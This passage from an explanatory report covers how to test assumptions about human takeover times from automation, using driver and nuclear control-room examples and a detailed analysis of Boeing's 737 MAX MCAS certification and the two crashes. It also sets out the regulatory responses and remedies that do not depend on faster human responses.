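Nuclear plants have even fewer real emergencies to compare with simulator results. *A Framework of HRA Data Collection in Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1996 report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which concluded that response times and deviations seemed "very similar" in simulations and real situations, but that it was difficult to generalise from the comparison. It also cites a 2004 study that found simulator response times directly comparable with those from real stressful conditions.

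They conclude that full-scope simulators are the most promising source of data on human reliability. That is reasonable when the alternative is expert judgement, but it is a weaker claim than that the times are right. The real events in such a comparison are presumably milder than the accidents for which a regulator needs the times, so the agreement may not hold for those accidents. A plant that keeps a wide margin depends less on absolute validity.

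### Checking the estimates after release

Before the system goes into service, a team should write down its predictions and define the events that start and end each timed measurement. For example, it might predict that after a sensor failure alert, no more than 3 per cent of drivers will steer or brake too late to avoid the hazard. It should also decide what result would make it change the system or restrict its use.

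The log then has to include every opportunity to intervene, whatever the outcome.

| Event to log | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Takeover or other intervention in time | The successes needed for a rate, and how much margin was left |
| Late, wrong or missing response, even if the automation then stopped safely | Failures that caused no harm |
| Intervention with no alert | A caught silent failure, or distrust of automation that was working |
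| Silent failure that nobody noticed at the time | Missed opportunities that no user will report |
| Unnecessary alert, whether or not the person acted | The false alerts that may affect later responses |

Each record needs the times of the first usable cue, the alert, the first input, the first effective input and the recovery. It also needs the calculated last moment for action, the conditions and the software version. To find silent failures that went unnoticed, analysts also have to search a random sample of ordinary trips, for instance by checking whether the sensor readings fit the vehicle's motion.

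Successful interventions are the easiest to miss in operational records. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, argues that the industry learns less than it could because it seldom examines how pilots avert harm. A union has an interest in making that point, but the same gap kept HERA, the NRC's project on incident reports, from producing error rates. Airlines already monitor flight data routinely, which offers a partial model for capturing these interventions. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance to TCAS*, guidance from the airlines' trade association IATA, covers using this monitoring to check how pilots respond to collision-avoidance alerts. One of its categories is an initial response opposite to the one required, a mistake that accident files would include only if it led to an accident.

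The team next has to compare the prediction with real takeovers of the same kind. In a constructed example, the team predicted before release that drivers would take over late in 3 per cent of sensor failures. The car's log for its first months contains 500 takeovers, of which 400 were planned handovers at motorway exits, all in time, and 100 followed sensor failures. Drivers were late in eight of those 100. If each case involved a different driver, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.5 to 15 per cent, so the prediction was too optimistic. Comparing it with the late rate across all 500 takeovers, 1.6 per cent, would wrongly suggest that drivers did better than predicted.

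To find out why those eight drivers were late, the team should interview a sample of drivers soon after the event, including some who responded in time. It can then restage the logged events in the simulator with the same cues, traffic and software, using new participants who don't know what is coming. If those participants respond much faster than the drivers did on the road, the team can add longer automated stretches or more realistic distractions, one at a time, to see which removes the difference.

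## When people lack the diagnosis or the time to intervene

Restaging a late takeover with new participants may show that the original driver did nothing unusual, because they do no better. The car may have given too little warning, or the same warning for two faults that need different responses. A trial can establish that people fail in such a situation, but better recording, such as a faster eye tracker or an interview after the run, will not give drivers the time or the cue they lacked.

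### Three checks before relying on a person

Before counting on a person as the backup for a particular fault, a team can ask three questions:

1. Do the available cues distinguish this fault from others that need a different response?
2. Can slow responders finish in time?
3. Does an effective action exist, and will it still work by the time the person takes it?

Engineers can check the cues mostly on paper. For each fault, they list everything the crew could see, hear or feel before the deadline, then look for faults that have the same list but need different remedies. In the earlier example, two control room faults raise the same alarm, but one requires closing a valve and the other requires leaving it open. If 70 per cent of these alarms come from the first fault and the other cues are identical, even the most skilled crew can do no better than close the valve every time and be wrong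 in 30 per cent of cases.

Experimenters can also easily check whether the correct action would still work when taken late. Software, or a pilot who knows the fault, takes the action as late as a slow crew would. If the simulated aircraft still crashes, there is little point in recruiting crews who haven't been told about the fault.

Only the question about time needs a full trial with surprised participants. A person can be the backup only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a manufacturer assumes the answers.

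### How one sensor moved the tail

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too high.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS activated only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

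The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A false high reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Pilots could stop each movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, which adjust the stabiliser electrically. If the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

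Boeing expected pilots to treat this as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known failure in which the trim motor keeps moving the tail when it should not. The procedure is to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust if they are on, cut off the trim motor with two switches, and trim by hand with a wheel.

### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator to find out how dangerous an unwanted MCAS movement would be. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and see the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

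The cause mattered because, on the accident flights, the false angle-of-attack reading also triggered both the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's tests included none of these warnings, so the pilots in the simulator had one problem with clear symptoms and did not have to find it among several others, as the accident crews did.

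In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with ordinary control inputs, without unusual skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would trim away any heavy forces at once and follow the memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

On this basis, Boeing classified the failure in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be rare and may reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The more serious categories are "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and a failure's category determines how much protection the design needs. The House Committee notes that Boeing's rating was too low to require a safeguard such as a second sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore helped to justify a design that depended on them instead of on such a safeguard.

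In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another engineer answered a similar question by saying, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. Participants in a review meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure. They evidently found these extra signals reassuring, but nobody had tested whether the signals would help pilots find the right procedure or distract them from it.

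### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing already had evidence that a pilot could be slow to respond. On 1 November 2012, an engineer emailed two test pilots about simulator runs in which the stabiliser ran away during a turn that the pilot steadily tightened. One pilot, with good teamwork, had responded in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten seconds to use the cutoff switches and found the condition catastrophic.

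The engineer asked whether trained pilots would react quickly enough for the failure to be rated "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate it "catastrophic". According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the faster pilot replied that more analysis was needed.

Boeing mentioned the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. In them, the company gave about four seconds as the typical response time and rated the failure hazardous if pilots had training and used teamwork. It said a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast.

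This rating applied to the tight turns and the "major" rating to normal flight, so the 2012 test does not directly contradict the "major" rating. But Aviation Week reports that the "major" rating was based partly on Boeing's belief that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, told the committee's staff in May 2020 that he had learned of the slow response only while preparing for the interview. He said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The FAA's administrator similarly replied that the agency knew an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots had a procedure. Boeing found no record of giving the FAA the internal documents.

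The committee's majority staff, who wrote the report, answered that these replies missed the point. They said everyone knew that doing nothing would be fatal, but in this case a trained test pilot had tried to intervene and been too slow. They concluded that Boeing had "simply assumed away" the danger.

The committee is right about what the test called into question, although two pilots cannot show how common slow responses are. If each pilot counts as one trial, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate is about 1 to 99 per cent. But if only one pilot in 100 were that slow, a two-pilot test would have had a 2 per cent chance of including one. Boeing had good reason to run a larger trial, and reason to run a new one in 2016, when it gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser.

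Little evidence supported the four-second figure. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) traces it to FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second for recognising a malfunction and up to three more for reacting. A review by several countries' aviation authorities found that manufacturers seemed to be using this guidance as a design assumption, but identified no studies that supported the times. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming, unlike airline pilots in service. In several FAA studies cited in the review, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions.

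### Three crews with the same fault

MCAS also misfired on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. The NTSB compared the three flights using the preliminary investigation reports.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Response to the nose-down movements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Lion Air flight | About 20° | Countered several, then cut off the trim motor and trimmed by hand | Landed |
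| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered two, the first only partly, then cut off the motor but apparently restored it later | Crashed |

None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain made his first corrective input with the trim switches about three seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after the movement began.

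The Lion Air 610 crew had much longer. MCAS activated more than 20 times over about six minutes, and the pilots kept trimming the nose back up. An evaluator who measured the time from each activation to the first trim input would have recorded a response every time. But each input only reversed the latest movement, and the crew never cut off the motor causing it. A few more minutes might not have saved them unless they had also worked out what was moving the tail.

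The Ethiopian crew came closer to the right response. After the second activation, the pilots discussed the cutoff switches and then used them to turn off the trim motor. The next step in the procedure was to trim by hand, but the aircraft was by then badly out of trim, and Aviation Week reports that the air loads made the hand wheel hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the motor back on to raise the nose electrically, and MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after their last input.

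The control column might not have been enough either. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot. Boeing had assumed that the column alone could return the aircraft to level flight and that repeated activations would be no worse than one.

### Why one recovery does not show that crews will cope

The pilots on the previous Lion Air flight noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. The captain switched off the electric trim motor, then switched it back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. Switching the motor off again stopped it. This was a sensible test because it identified the electric trim as the cause without requiring the crew to explain all the alerts. They flew the rest of the way using manual trim, with the stick shaker vibrating throughout.

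The earlier crew's recovery shows that at least one crew could find an effective action. The action was therefore feasible in the NRC's terms, but not necessarily reliable. The three flights were not a random sample, since the earlier flight attracted attention only because the same aircraft crashed on its next one. Even if they had been, one success in three would leave a 95 per cent interval for the success rate of about 1 to 91 per cent.

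The crew had also recovered without finding the underlying fault. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. The aircraft took off again with its two sensors still 20 degrees apart. A trial that ended with the safe landing would have recorded a success and missed the danger to the next crew.

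### What regulators have changed

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA make Boeing, and then other manufacturers of large aircraft, consider every alert and indication that could accompany such a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that help crews identify the most urgent action.

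In 2020, Congress passed a law that requires aircraft manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on test data, analysis or other technical validation. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review of existing assumptions. After that, the FAA may not approve a new airliner design that doesn't meet it. The law also requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations.

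Another provision, reproduced in the FAA's *N 8110.120*, requires applicants to disclose newly discovered information that would materially alter what they have submitted. This makes it harder for a company to withhold a result like that of the 2012 test, though an applicant could still argue that one slow run was not material.

Industry has done part of the remaining work. In 2023, GAMA called for a method of demonstrating realistic response times that covers recognition and reaction and accounts for surprise. Its *Predictive Flightcrew HEA* (2024) sets out a method for predicting crew errors, which includes defining the assumptions behind the analysis.

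Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA intended to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. In September 2025, the agency's list of guidance, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, included no title about validating assumptions on pilot response. The list predates the deadline and may be incomplete, so it doesn't show whether the FAA met its target.

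### When more time barely helps

To add wrong diagnoses to the time-reliability curve described earlier, let *d* be the proportion of crews that settle on one. The rest diagnose correctly but may still be late:

failure = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *P*(*T* > *t*)

*T* is the response time of a crew with the right diagnosis, and *t* is the time available. In the earlier invented case, with a median of 4 seconds and σ of 0.5, 3.3 per cent of these crews miss a 10-second deadline. If *d* is 0.10, the failure rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.033, or about 13 per cent. Doubling the time to 20 seconds almost eliminates late responses, but the failure rate falls only to about 10 per cent.

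| Time available | *d* = 0.10 | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 39% | 36% | 33% |
| 10 s | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 20 s | 10% | 5% | 1% |

The best remedy depends on how much time people already have and how often they misdiagnose the problem. With 5 seconds available and *d* at 0.10, doubling the time cuts the failure rate from 39 to 13 per cent, while halving wrong diagnoses cuts it only to 36 per cent. With 10 seconds available and the same *d*, halving wrong diagnoses helps more than doubling the time.

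The model treats *d* as fixed, but given more time, some crews will realise they were wrong and start again. In the Korean control room data, crews corrected two of their eight wrong diagnoses. If a quarter of the crews with a wrong diagnosis in the invented case corrected it in the extra 10 seconds and still finished in time, the failure rate would be about 7.6 per cent instead of 10. Extra time could also make diagnosis worse, for example if more alerts appear and hide the useful one.

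The model also assumes that the right action works whenever the crew takes it before the deadline. That would be wrong for a control that gets harder to move as the aircraft speeds up, as the hand wheel did on the Ethiopian flight. The team would have to define the deadline as the last moment when a typical pilot could still turn the wheel.

A trial can estimate *d* by counting the crews whose first choice of procedure is wrong, if the simulator reproduces all the alerts.

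### Whether training can supply the diagnosis

Pilots may not need obvious cues if they know what to look for, but MAX pilots had no chance to learn. The FAA had approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and most crews first heard of it after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's own documents made the "hazardous" rating conditional on training pilots to recognise a runaway.

In November 2018, a Boeing official also told the American Airlines pilots' union that the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever had caused it. This is a fair argument, because a pilot can cut off the motor without knowing which sensor has failed. But the pilot must first realise that the stabiliser is the most urgent problem, which is difficult when the stick shaker is warning of a stall and the airspeed is in doubt. Unlike a continuous runaway, MCAS also stopped after about ten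 seconds or when the pilot trimmed, then started again.

The FAA tried to supply the diagnosis in an emergency directive nine days after the first crash. The agency told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if the tail moved by itself and at least one of nine other signs was present. It had removed the name MCAS from the draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots and tempt them to troubleshoot. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later.

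Endsley, who studies situation awareness, told the House Committee that the directive's long list of symptoms did not identify the MCAS failure well enough. She added that the directive required no training on the system, and that the cues differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis. The directive may have helped the Ethiopian crew think of using the cutoff switches. They used them but still crashed, so knowing about the switches was not enough.

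Training is a good remedy when faults produce different cues but pilots haven't learned to tell them apart. A manufacturer can check whether the training worked with a delayed, randomised retest like the one described earlier, using both the MCAS fault with all its alerts and a similar-looking fault, such as one that sets off the stick shaker and airspeed disagreement alert without moving the tail. If the trained crews cut off the trim motor in both cases, they have learned to react to the alerts without diagnosing the fault.

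When different faults give identical cues, training can only teach crews which guess is right more often, or how to get more information, as the Lion Air captain did by switching the motor back on. Training also cannot lighten a control that is too heavy to move. It may shorten the time crews need to respond, but designers who rely on this have to allow for pilots who learned the response long ago and have never used it.

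### Remedies that do not depend on faster people

If training is not enough, the team has to change the system or how people use it.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer diagnosis | Gives the person cues that identify the fault or the urgent action | The new message may be wrong or add to the clutter |
| Longer safe holding | Keeps the system safe while the person works out what to do | The system may need the part that has failed |
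| Automatic recovery | Removes the need for a human response | The software may act on false data |
| Narrower use | Keeps the system out of situations in which the person cannot cope | Users may go beyond the limits |
| No release | Avoids the new hazard altogether | Society loses any benefits, including safer operation |

*Clearer diagnosis* suits crews that have enough time but choose the wrong procedure. The MAX was supposed to have an alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, but it did not work on most of the aircraft. A working alert would have pointed to the faulty sensor, but it might not have helped a pilot who had never heard of MCAS and so didn't know that this sensor could move the tail. A message such as "automatic trim fault: cut off trim" would have been more useful, if the software could detect the fault reliably.

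*Longer safe holding* helps people who would diagnose the fault correctly if they had longer. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver watching the road, takes this approach. After a takeover request, the car keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car begins slowing to a stop in its lane. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting this manoeuvre, but it can start immediately after a severe failure.

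The exception matters in the constructed motorway case, in which the car asked for help 3 seconds after its forward sensor failed. It was then 270 metres from the lorry and travelling at 30 metres per second. If it had waited another 10 seconds, it would have hit the lorry before it began to slow. Braking immediately at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 113 metres, even if the driver never looked up. Because the car could not see the lorry, it would have to stop whenever this sensor failed, whether or not the road ahead was clear. Stopping in a motorway lane exposes it to traffic from behind, so the team would have to compare that risk with the risk of driving on without the sensor.

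Automatic recovery is the strongest remedy when people could not realistically be given enough time to intervene. But it adds another piece of automation that can fail, and MCAS was itself software that intervened without pilot input. The MAX returned to service in the United States from late 2020 with a version of MCAS that compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. This version also activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can overcome its effect by pulling on the column. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but the faulty one does not need to be identified, because switching MCAS off is much safer than letting it act on a false reading.

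This change reduces the dependence on pilots but does not make them respond any faster. Even in 2012, the design did not have to rely on one sensor, since the version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker used two.

A manufacturer can also *narrow the use* of a system, for example by limiting a car to speeds low enough for it to stop within the range of its remaining sensors. The limit works best if the system enforces it, because a user relying on the manual has to recognise when the limit applies, which may be as hard as recognising the fault.

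Sometimes the evidence supports not releasing a system, at least until its design changes. Manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research concluding that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. One concern was sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. If the pilot on duty became ill, the resting pilot would have to wake up, reach the controls and work out what was happening before intervening. The pilot on duty would also have no colleague to catch mistakes.

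A simulator trial could measure how long the resting pilot takes to return and how often that pilot misjudges the situation. If the slow pilots return too late, recording more pilots will only make the estimate more precise. The manufacturer would need a cockpit that can keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot is ready, and a new trial to show that it does.
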